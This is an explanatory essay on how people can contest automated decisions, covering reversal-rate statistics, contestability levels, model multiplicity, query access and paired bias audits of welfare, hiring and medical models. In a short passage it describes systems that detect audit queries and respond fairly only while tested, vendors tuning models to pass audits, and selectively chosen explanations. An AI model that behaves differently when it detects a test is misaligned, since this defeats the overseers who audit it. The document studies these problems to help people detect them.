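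The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn, so it does not measure the share of all decisions that are wrong. Suppose the invented city cuts 1,000 benefits in a year, and 110 of the people affected appeal and 90 win. The reversal rate is 90/110, or 82%, but nobody has checked the other 890 cuts. The city could have made anywhere from 90 mistakes (9% of its decisions), if all 890 were right, to 980 (98%), if all were wrong.

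The same reasoning works for any numbers. With N decisions, A appeals and R reversals, the share of wrong decisions lies between

R/N and (R + N − A)/N.

The distance between these limits is (N − A)/N, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. It does not depend on how many appellants win. In the invented city it is 89 percentage points, and appeals can reduce it only if there are more of them. For the Medicare Advantage refusals, the limits are also about 9% and 98%.

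Even this range assumes that appeal reviewers are always right. It also counts every reversal as a mistake in the original decision, although some appellants win because they submit a document the first decision-maker never had. Whether the original decision was wrong in such a case depends on whether the office should have asked for the document.

To narrow the range, the invented city would have to re-examine a random sample of the cuts that nobody appealed. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the unappealed cuts more accurate than the appealed ones. If the unappealed cuts were wrong half as often, for example, about 45% of all the cuts would be wrong. But people also fail to appeal because they are ill, cannot read the letter or have no time, and their cases may be just as strong. The appeals don't show which effect is larger.

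In the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's algorithm, the plaintiffs allege an error rate of about 90%, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. A reversal rate from so few cases cannot establish how often the algorithm errs. On these figures alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. The plaintiffs may well be right that the algorithm is bad, and the low appeal rate supports their claim that the insurer could get away with errors.

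In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the two sides calculated reversal rates for disability decisions from different groups of cases, which gave 58.6% for certain appealed decisions and 3.3% overall. The Supreme Court considered such bare statistics a poor measure of whether a procedure was fair. A low overall rate is no more reliable than a high rate among appeals, because it counts every unappealed decision as correct.

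Platforms report much larger numbers. The European Commission said in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These totals include both automated and human decisions. Outside bodies may overturn a higher share because platforms are too lenient when reviewing their own decisions, or because users mainly bring them their strongest cases.

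Landau and colleagues advise agencies to watch the number of challenges, since a high number may be a sign of a faulty system. This is good advice as long as nobody treats a low number as proof that the system works, or tries to reduce it by making appeals harder. Reversal rates can also mislead. Suppose that 300 of the invented city's 1,000 cuts are wrong each year. In the first year, 110 people appeal and 90 win, a reversal rate of 82%. The city then writes a clearer letter, and the next year 400 people appeal and 220 win. The reversal rate falls to 55%, although the city makes as many wrong cuts as before and 130 more people get their benefits back than in the first year.

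## What shows that a single decision was wrong

To measure how often a system errs, we need to know what the correct decisions would have been. Freiesleben and colleagues work this out by comparing three versions of the same decision. Their scheme fits the invented city's choice of whom to re-examine. The city wants to find people who no longer qualify for their benefit, but it can't know in advance who they are, so its model estimates the probability that each person no longer qualifies. Suppose the 2,000 highest estimates this year are those above 0.30, so the cut-off is 0.30.

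Let y be 1 if a person no longer qualifies and 0 if she still does. Let x be the true values of the features that the model uses, such as who lives at her address, and let r be the values in the city's records. Among people with features x, a share p(x) no longer qualify. The model estimates that share from the records as q(r), and t is the cut-off.

- The normatively correct decision follows the facts: pick her if y = 1.
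- The epistemically correct decision makes the best possible use of her true features: pick her if p(x) > t.
- The actual decision relies on the model and the records: pick her if q(r) > t.

"Epistemic" means related to knowledge. "Normative" here refers only to the city's own aim, whether or not that aim is just. A decision is epistemically or normatively contestable if it differs from the decision that is correct in that same sense.

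A decision can be wrong in one of these ways and right in the other. Suppose a third of the people who share the claimant's true features no longer qualify. That is above the city's cut-off of 0.30, so its own rule requires it to pick her, even if she still qualifies. If she does, her selection is normatively wrong but epistemically correct. The city accepted such mistakes when it set the cut-off, but it never agreed to pick people because of an outdated address.

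Two weaker levels also cover people who resemble the claimant. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model would make an epistemically wrong decision about her or someone with very similar features. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its probability estimate is wrong for her or someone similar, even if the error changes no decision.

| Level | What is wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
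| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the facts | Relevant facts that the model never saw |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true features justify | Wrong data about her, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | A decision about her or someone similar | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | A probability estimate for her or someone similar | LIME |

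Almost every model makes a mistake somewhere, so neither of the weaker levels is a good enough reason to reverse a decision.

### Why explanations stop short

Many researchers have hoped that people could find mistakes by comparing an explanation of the model with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three popular kinds of explanation, generously assuming that the common sense was correct.

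A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German dataset of 1,000 loans. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more. Two requests this similar surely deserve the same answer, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them, but the applicant cannot tell which. If the lender should have refused both, her refusal was right, and the model's mistake was that it would have approved the larger loan.

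This tree was a poor model. It was right in 68% of the test cases, but 70% of the loans in the data were good, so a lender that approved everyone would have been right more often. An accurate model will produce fewer absurd results, but the same reasoning applies to the ones that remain.

In a toy example, each loan applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals her true probability of repaying. The lender should approve everyone above 0.5. Its model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x for people below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.20, and her counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan at 0.26. Treating two such similar people differently is a fault, but the lender should have refused them both.

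LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many small changes to a person's data, records how the model's output responds, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula gives each feature a weight, which is positive if a higher value raises the estimate. For the same German applicant, the loan amount had a positive weight, suggesting that the model treated her as a safer borrower if she asked for more money. If she rightly expects the opposite, and the formula fits the model closely enough, she has shown that some of the model's estimates are wrong. But those estimates may all still fall on the correct side of the cut-off. In the toy model, the estimate for an applicant at x = 0.60 is 0.80 and falls as x increases, when it should rise, but the model still correctly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

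The anchors method is used to find a set of conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. In the German data, a second, simpler tree refused every applicant who had certain types of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Someone may know a good reason to approve some of these applicants, such as large savings. If the reason is sound and applies to enough of the applicants who meet the refusal conditions, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about the applicant contesting the decision.

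This last result is limited to claimants whom the rule doesn't cover. In the toy example that Freiesleben and colleagues use to prove it, the applicant is at 0.55, while the rule covers only people below 0.5. If a sound rule does cover the claimant and the model decided the other way, the decision about her is wrong. She can prove that with the rule and her own data, without an Anchor. The argument will then be about whether the rule is sound, and many rules of thumb have exceptions. For example, someone with a high salary but heavy debts may not repay.

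### Evidence that can reverse a decision

#### Wrong data about her

Suppose the claimant in the invented city has a score of 0.34 while the records wrongly list her former partner at her address. The city corrects the entry and runs the model again, and her score drops to 0.22. The city can hardly defend her selection, because it would have to argue that its own model is less accurate with correct data. If the score had dropped only to 0.31, the city would still have to correct the address, but the selection would stand.

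She therefore needs to see her file, and someone has to run the model with the corrected entry. Freiesleben and colleagues call the ability to try other inputs "what-if access". Their scheme assumes a fixed cut-off, but the city picks the top 2,000, so removing her would move the next person onto the list. The simplest solution is to do only 1,999 re-examinations that year.

#### Facts the model never saw

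If software flags a student's essay as cheating, her drafts and version history may show that she wrote it herself. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They rely on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence. They also prove that the best possible predictor with extra information makes, on average, no more mistakes than the best possible predictor without it.

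Suppose the model in the invented city gives the claimant a high score because her income changed five times in a year. Her income varies because she works as a substitute cook in several schools, and she reported every change on time, but the model has no input for either fact. Given her employers' letters, the real probability could be below the cut-off even if every entry in her file is correct.

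Nobody can check this by running the model again, because the model has no input for the new fact. The claimant has to persuade an official that the letters lower the probability enough. The proof about perfect predictors is of limited help to her because it assumes that the extra facts are known for everyone, while a claimant will submit only the ones that favor her. The official should therefore ask for any other documents that someone in her position would normally have. Freiesleben and colleagues think hearing such evidence is especially important when the model is weak or the case is uncertain.

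#### Twenty models that disagree

Developers make many choices that have no right answer, such as the random numbers that training starts with. If they repeat the process with different choices, they get models that are equally accurate overall but give some people different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the invented city's vendor trains 20 such models and runs them all on the claimant's corrected file, and 11 of them pick her.

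Only one answer is epistemically correct given her features. Eleven of the 20 models pick her and nine do not, so at least nine are wrong about her. Unless the vendor had a good reason to prefer the model it sold to the city, there is at least a 45% chance that the city is using a wrong one. In general, if a share a of the models picks someone, the chance of an error is at least the smaller of a and 1 − a.

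This minimum can never exceed 50%, so multiplicity alone cannot show that a decision was probably wrong. But the city cannot justify its choice by citing the model's accuracy, because with any of nine equally accurate models it would have taken no action against her. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as grounds for reversal. It clearly meets Huang and Grote's lower standard for triggering a review, which is a serious possibility of error. Whether it should also be enough to reverse the decision depends on who should get the benefit of the doubt.

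Agreement among the models would not prove the decision was right. If they all learned from the same biased investigations, all 20 could wrongly pick her. Whoever chooses the models could also skew the result. A vendor could train 20 near-copies of the original, or an advocate could keep training new ones until one cleared her client. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want a random sample of plausible, well-performing models, drawn without regard to the claimant's data.

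### Letting claimants query the model

Huang and Grote examined whether counterfactual explanations would reveal common kinds of error. Such explanations are a poor way to find clerical mistakes. In one imaginary case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts or income incorrectly. The explanation would alert her to the mistake only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio, and the bank could more easily have shown her the record.

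An explanation may also be useless without expert knowledge. In another imaginary case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, will suffer from chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. This makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much. He can use the explanation to challenge the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

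Counterfactual explanations are most useful for showing discrimination. If a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, that may be enough to challenge the rejection. This is compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' argument, because she is objecting to the use of her race, whether or not it made the prediction more accurate.

It can be difficult to get an explanation that shows a decision was wrong. Software usually searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as another year of work experience. But changing both an applicant's race and her gender might reverse the decision even if changing either one alone would not. With three such features there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which explanations to give can also leave out the damaging ones, a practice known as "explanation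 hacking".

Huang and Grote propose letting claimants query the model a limited number of times with variations they choose, helped by a case worker who knows the system and the law. In the invented city, the claimant could remove her former partner from the file, then change her number of children, and see what happened to her score.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a similar proposal in more detail. People would have 30 days after a decision to request access and could make up to 50 queries to the version of the model used in their case. They could appeal if, for instance, a change that should not matter reversed the outcome or moved them by more than 15 percentile points. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60, and the employer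 has to explain why. The appeal does not succeed automatically, which is the right design because a jump between two similar files may prove that the model is wrong about one of them without showing which.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least some access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. As Stewart acknowledges, this does not show that access caused the success, since challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and to reach court. Stewart classified every case alone, and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. The measure therefore partly reflects how strong their case already was.

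#### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

People could use queries to learn how to manipulate a system. In the invented city, someone who no longer qualifies might discover which false entry would keep her off next year's list. Huang and Grote add that privileged people tend to be better able to exploit this knowledge. Stewart would let only licensed representatives query fraud-detection systems. That rule would suit the city's model, provided someone paid for the representatives.

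Companies could also cheat by using software that detects a claimant's test and responds fairly to it, while still discriminating in real decisions. Stewart compares this to fraud in vehicle emissions tests, and wants regulators to run unannounced tests and inspect records of how the system handles each query.

Repeated queries can also let someone copy a model or infer private information from its answers. Limiting the number of queries helps, but the right limit depends on the model. If a score is the sum of 15 weighted inputs, anyone who receives exact scores can work out the whole formula from 16 well-chosen queries. Stewart's limit of 50 would not protect these simple models, which are the easiest to explain, and claimants could also pool their results. The invented city could tell people only whether each variation would be picked. This would reveal less about the model but would hide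 a fall in the score from 0.34 to 0.31.

Other people's privacy is a better reason for restrictions than the vendor's trade secrets, at least when the city bought the model with public money. A case worker could run the queries on the city's computers and show the claimant only the results that matter to her case.

#### When a language model decides

Someone contesting a language model's decision can ask the model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models that predicted people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. When asked for any change that would reverse a prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. For example, to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the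 time.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one that was too small. In the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Newer models may be better at this, but a review body doesn't have to rely on their suggestions. It can alter the file and submit it in a fresh session, as the researchers did to check each suggestion.

### The deployer's own aims

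Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the deployer's own aims. This is useful in a negotiation, because the invented city can admit a mistake without accepting anyone else's values. But a claimant cannot use this standard to challenge the city's aims, its cut-off of 0.30 or its decision to score people at all. Suppose single parents in the city are more likely to no longer qualify, because their circumstances change more often. Picking them for that reason could be epistemically correct in every case, yet the organisations suing the French family benefits agency call this kind of targeting discrimination.

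Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and set aside ethical objections, which the literature on fairness covers. They also acknowledge that their account works best when both sides want the same thing, as when a bank wants to lend to people who will repay and the applicant is one of them. In the invented city, people who no longer qualify want to stay off the list just as much as those who still qualify.

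*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability more broadly, to include changing how a system makes future decisions. Its formula for measuring contestability adds up three weighted parts, one of which is the success rate of challenges in the group where that rate is lowest. This creates an odd incentive, because an agency that rarely makes mistakes will lose few challenges and score worse than a careless agency that constantly has to correct itself.

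A claimant who rejects the city's aims has to argue from discrimination law or politics, and may need tests across many cases to show a pattern.

### A rule for ties

If any disagreement between models were grounds for contesting a decision, a deployer might have to review a large share of its cases. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in studies of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, simple linear models gave conflicting predictions for 44% of the people tested and decision trees for 69%.

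*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement among alternatives to RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate alternatives and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. All 78 agreed in nearly 70% of the cases, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, even though the models weighted the inputs quite differently. Singh and Castillo had kept only models that treated different groups similarly and never raised a person's risk score for making progress, which may have reduced the disagreement.

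Even so, about 30% of these people could have pointed to at least one model that disagreed with the rest. Most of them were close to the threshold. A deployer could require a minimum split, such as five models out of 20, before it opens a review, but it would still need to decide what happens to the people who meet that minimum.

Disagreement between models matters less if officials don't rely on the scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models placed more than 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and admissions officers saw the score from one of them, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favorable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. But these officers also read essays and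 references, and the university never accepted or rejected anyone on the score alone. In the invented city, the model draws up the list, so an arbitrary difference between models directly determines who has to send in bank statements.

Meyer and colleagues asked members of the public how to settle a case when two equally good models disagree. The options were to keep the original model's answer, choose at random, train a more complex model, ask a human expert, always give the person the good outcome, or always give them the bad one. People preferred asking an expert. They strongly opposed keeping the original answer and liked random choice least, although some philosophers consider it the fairest method.

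Researchers have developed versions of several of these options. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical AI, found that a group of models makes fewer arbitrary predictions and is more accurate if it gives no answer when its members disagree. A doctor can then decide those cases. In the invented city, however, an official could settle a tie only by looking into the claimant's file, which is a milder form of the check she wants to avoid.

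*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes another approach, which is to find the cases where models disagree and adjust their predictions to bring them closer together. Meyer and colleagues warn that combining models into a more complex one can hide the disagreement, which makes the result harder to challenge.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubts should be resolved in the defendant's favor, and describe the rule as a built-in appeal for people who cannot find out that another model would have helped them. In their test, the rule wrongly classified 28% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 43% for single models of a similar type. It also missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single models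 and 84% for the tool now in use.

They suggest considering the same approach wherever a decision punishes people. A re-examination is not officially a punishment, but a mistaken one harms the recipient far more than the city. The invented city could rank everyone by their lowest score and still re-examine 2,000 people.

If the city kept the cut-off at 0.30 instead, the result would depend heavily on the number of models. Suppose 90% of all possible models would pick a certain person. The chance that at least one model would clear that person is 41% with five models (1 − 0.9^5) but 88% with 20. The city would therefore have to fix the number of models before it saw anyone's results, or it could clear almost anybody by training more.

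## Counterfactual tests of a whole system

When the invented city's model picks a woman for re-examination, she may suspect that it picks women too readily. She can't tell from her own file whether she is right, so the question has to be settled with a counterfactual test of the whole system. Someone runs the system on many pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as recorded gender, and counts how often the output changes.

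The method comes from research on hiring discrimination. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers applications that match on everything relevant to the job but carry different signals of race or gender. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats this as the traditional way to measure hiring discrimination. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported the best-known example, from Boston and Chicago, in 2004. Applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap in that experiment at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation,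 while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1.

Models are easier to test than employers. A recruiter who receives the same résumé twice under different names will notice, so researchers have to vary the applications and compare averages. A model can score the same résumé under both names, so researchers can compare the two scores directly.

Computer scientists have used the same idea to define fairness. A decision about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same if she had belonged to a different group. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which tested language models on emergency patients, takes this definition from Matt Kusner and colleagues. Changing one field in a file only approximates this counterfactual, because if a woman had been a man, her work history might also have been different, and the altered file leaves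 it unchanged.

### Designing the test

The tester first needs a trait to vary. Gender, age and ethnic origin are obvious choices because the law protects them, but the people the system scores may know of others. For example, recipients in the invented city could ask for pairs with and without a former partner at the address, to test the claimant's suspicion about outdated records.

The pairs have to be realistic. If the tester draws 400 recipients' files at random, copies each one and changes the recorded gender in the copy, some other entries may no longer make sense, such as past maternity pay for a man. Domain experts should check the pairs and correct or drop the ones that could not occur.

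Someone also has to write the plan before anyone sees a result. It should name the trait, the number of pairs, the version of the model, the statistic and the size of difference the review body would consider too large. A tester who tries 20 irrelevant traits, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). Independent critics should hold the plan and the pairs, because a vendor that held them could drop a trait that looked unfavourable or adjust the model to pass.

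Finally, the tester has to know that the test can detect a disparity when there is one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted artificial disparities in their data to check whether their method would find them. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

### A worked example

The invented city's tester runs all 400 pairs at the usual cut-off of 0.30, with these results:

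| | Man's version picked | Man's version not picked |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's version picked** | 20 | 30 |
| **Woman's version not picked** | 12 | 338 |

In 358 pairs, the gender made no difference. In 30, the model picked only the woman, and in 12 only the man. McNemar's test uses just the 42 pairs that changed. If gender pushed scores in neither direction overall, each of these pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the tester would expect about 21 of each. With b changes against women and c against men, the statistic is

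(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324/42 = 7.7.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so a split this uneven would rarely occur by chance. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. That gives a statistic of 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.009.

How convincing this result is depends on which traits the tester planned to test. If the critics named gender in advance as the only trait to test, a p-value of 0.005 is strong evidence. If the tester tried 20 traits, the usual simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, and 0.005 is above the resulting threshold of 0.0025.

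The p-value also does not measure the size of the effect. With enough pairs, even a gap too small to matter would be statistically significant. Here the model picked 50 of the women's versions (12.5%) and 32 of the men's (8%), a gap of 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 7.6. If 10,000 of the city's 20,000 recipients are women, the model would pick about 450 more of them each year than if the same files had said "man". The true number could plausibly be between 140 and 760.

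A small test can miss a gap that matters. If the real difference were 2 points, or 200 women a year, a test with 400 pairs and about 42 changes would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The city therefore could not cite a test that found no gap as proof of equal treatment.

The test shows that this version of the model responds to the gender field, and more often to women's disadvantage. It would also give the claimant in the invented city the signs of a pattern that the court required before hearing a complaint about the system. But the test does not show that women are more likely than men to be on the actual list, because other differences between their files could cancel the effect. It also does not show that the higher scores are inaccurate, although using gender may be unlawful even if they are accurate. Only a woman whose own selection disappears when the field is changed could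 use the result directly in an appeal.

### Rotterdam's model, scored twice

Lighthouse Reports ran this kind of test on the model that Rotterdam used to rank welfare recipients. The reporters spent nearly two years getting the material. Rotterdam gave them the model file and its source code but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. The city then accidentally left that data, without names or postcodes, in the source code of a file of charts.

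The reporters made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored every row in both. They counted a score as high if it fell within the range of the top 10% of scores in the original data, the threshold in Rotterdam's code. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score. When the reporters varied the inputs that recorded command of Dutch, people with poor Dutch were about 2.22 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch.

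The reporters also compared the real groups without changing any data, and got different results. Parents were overrepresented among the high scores by a factor of nearly 1.7, but by a factor of only 1.09 when they gave everyone one child in one copy of the data and none in the other. So most of the difference came from other things parents had in common, such as past relationships. Gender showed the opposite pattern, with women's average score only 0.01 higher than men's in the real data but almost 0.02 higher when only gender varied.

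The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations to help choose combinations of traits to test. One combination described a migrant mother with money problems and poor Dutch. When the reporters gave everyone in the data these traits, the model was more than five times as likely to flag them as when it scored them all as single Dutch men, a difference that testing one trait at a time would not have found.

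Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the higher scores were accurate, because Rotterdam withheld the results of the past investigations. The data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, although age influenced the score more than anything else. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had suggested the same.

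The city could have run much of this analysis itself. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but officials told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run it. The French family benefits agency, the CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### Why audits of language models disagree

A language model reads free text, so the tester usually has to signal a trait through a name, a pronoun or a description. The model may also answer the same question differently if asked again. Large, careful audits of these models have led to conflicting conclusions.

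The results of these tests depend partly on the model. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real American job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black or White name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, picked only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names even after a correction for multiple tests, by up to 3 points. The pattern may well reflect changes in how companies train their models, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but only one of the models tested dates from 2023.

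The effect of changing a candidate's name can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, and found little bias. When they added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. A vendor that ran only the simpler test would have missed this bias and reported that the system was fair.

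A gap can also come from signals other than the name. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by between 1% and 2.8%. The men's versions also contained words such as "technical" where the women's had "understanding". A smaller experiment, with 300 résumés and four models, tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine wording raised the estimate every time. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but for only one when they played a senior expert. Real résumés do contain such wording, so the combined test is realistic, but a court would still want to know how much of the gap comes from the candidate's gender and how much from the wording.

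The design of an audit sometimes creates the disparity it measures. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés in pairs. When the models had to choose one, they mostly picked the first, and the comparisons with Anglo applicants produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of them did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

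Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit files and emergency cases. None of the 36 comparisons by race and gender that they planned in advance was significant after correction. In the lending part, the models judged 12 credit files under 40 different names. The researchers found no reliable gap in scores or approvals, but their ranking test was too imprecise to exclude a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. In an extra experiment, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower when the instructions changed, but the researchers found that they had given the two groups different applications. The effect disappeared when they compared the groups on shared applications.

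#### Medical advice

In *EQUITRIAGE*, five models assigned an urgency level to 9,346 emergency cases, each in a male and a female version. Depending on the model, the two versions received different levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. These rates don't show which sex was rated less urgent. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its differences were nearly balanced, with a slight tilt against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Asking models to reason step by step increased the number of differences for four of the five.

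The same two researchers found much less in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a study of pain treatment (Young and Matthews, 2026). They ran 17 models in 24 configurations and made 1,386 comparisons by race and sex. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. They could rule out meaningful differences in the models' assessments of pain severity, but were less certain about opioids.

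Two features of the pain study would improve almost any audit. First, it measures how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Mistral's ministral-3 changed its answer about strong opioids in 17% of these repeats, and in 19% of cases when the patient's identity changed. Without the first figure, the second would look like serious bias. Second, the study uses several names for each group. Google's gemma3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The ratings for the other White man, Todd Walsh, were much like those for everyone else.

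Audits that vary social circumstances have found larger effects. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients than for others with the same symptoms. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. An auditor who varies only race and sex could miss these differences, which is another reason to ask patients which traits to vary.

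A published audit is therefore weak evidence about another deployer's system, even one that uses the same model. In the pain study, two copies of gemma3 running on different software at different numerical precision recommended the high opioid dose at rates about 24 percentage points apart. A deployer needs to test its own configuration and repeat the test after each update. These tests can be inexpensive, since the commercial models' answers in the pain study cost less than $15. In the invented city, the obstacle would be access to the vendor's model.

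### Proxies

If the invented city's vendor responded to a bad result in the obvious way, by removing the gender field, the two files in each pair would often become identical. The test would then find no changes, even if the model relied heavily on other entries that reveal a person's gender.

Such clues are hard to remove. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés that listed the same language and differed only in a passage about activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time, and every time when the clues were explicit. With subtle clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. The clues did not noticeably affect the suitability scores, so a model may infer a trait without using it. But Karvonen and Marks did find bias when the only clue was an affiliation with a historically Black college or a mostly White one.

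Removing personal details can still help. *EQUITRIAGE* found that taking out name, age and gender lowered the share of answers Gemini-3-Flash changed from 11.7% to 0.5%, with little loss of accuracy. The lower figure is about the rate at which its answers changed anyway. Taking out these details also eliminated DeepSeek's bias against women, but restoring age brought part of it back.

A tester should therefore also vary likely proxies, including those the Rotterdam commission rejected, such as postcode and low literacy. She should also compare how often the model selects real men and real women. That comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it still works if someone deletes a field.

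### Unrealistic pairs

A tester who changes one entry may create a person who could not exist. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 rules linking Rotterdam's inputs, such as that a parent must have at least one child, and applied them to its altered data. The reporters acknowledge that some of their hypothetical people may still be odd, such as someone over 60 with a young child. A model's training data contains few such cases, so its scores for them may mean little.

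*Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, defends the use of imperfect pairs. It argues that some of its artificial résumés may contain implausible careers, but the comparison should remain fair because both versions share them. This reasoning fails when the change itself makes only one version implausible, as with the man who once received maternity pay. Domain experts could check for this by reviewing the files one at a time, without being told which are the originals. If they can usually tell, the pairs are not good enough.

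The study also argues that artificial résumés probably understate bias, because real ones contain more signals of a person's background. That is plausible, and a reason to start from real files where privacy allows.

### Can race change while all else stays the same?

In a 2019 law review article, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to the reasoning behind paired tests, which treat race as something a researcher can change while the rest of the person stays fixed. In her view, race consists of social meanings and relations that also shape what a name, a school or a neighbourhood signifies, so nobody can hold all of those constant and change only race. On this view, calling a treatment discriminatory is partly a moral judgement about what it does to people in that social position, and measuring a difference is not enough to make that judgement.

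Research on language models supports part of this. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. Across 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice, the type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Black and White cues of the same type shifted the answers in almost the same way (correlation 0.98), while different types of cue for the same group agreed much less (0.66). For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and others that it favoured White users. If race had a single effect, the four methods should have given roughly the same result.

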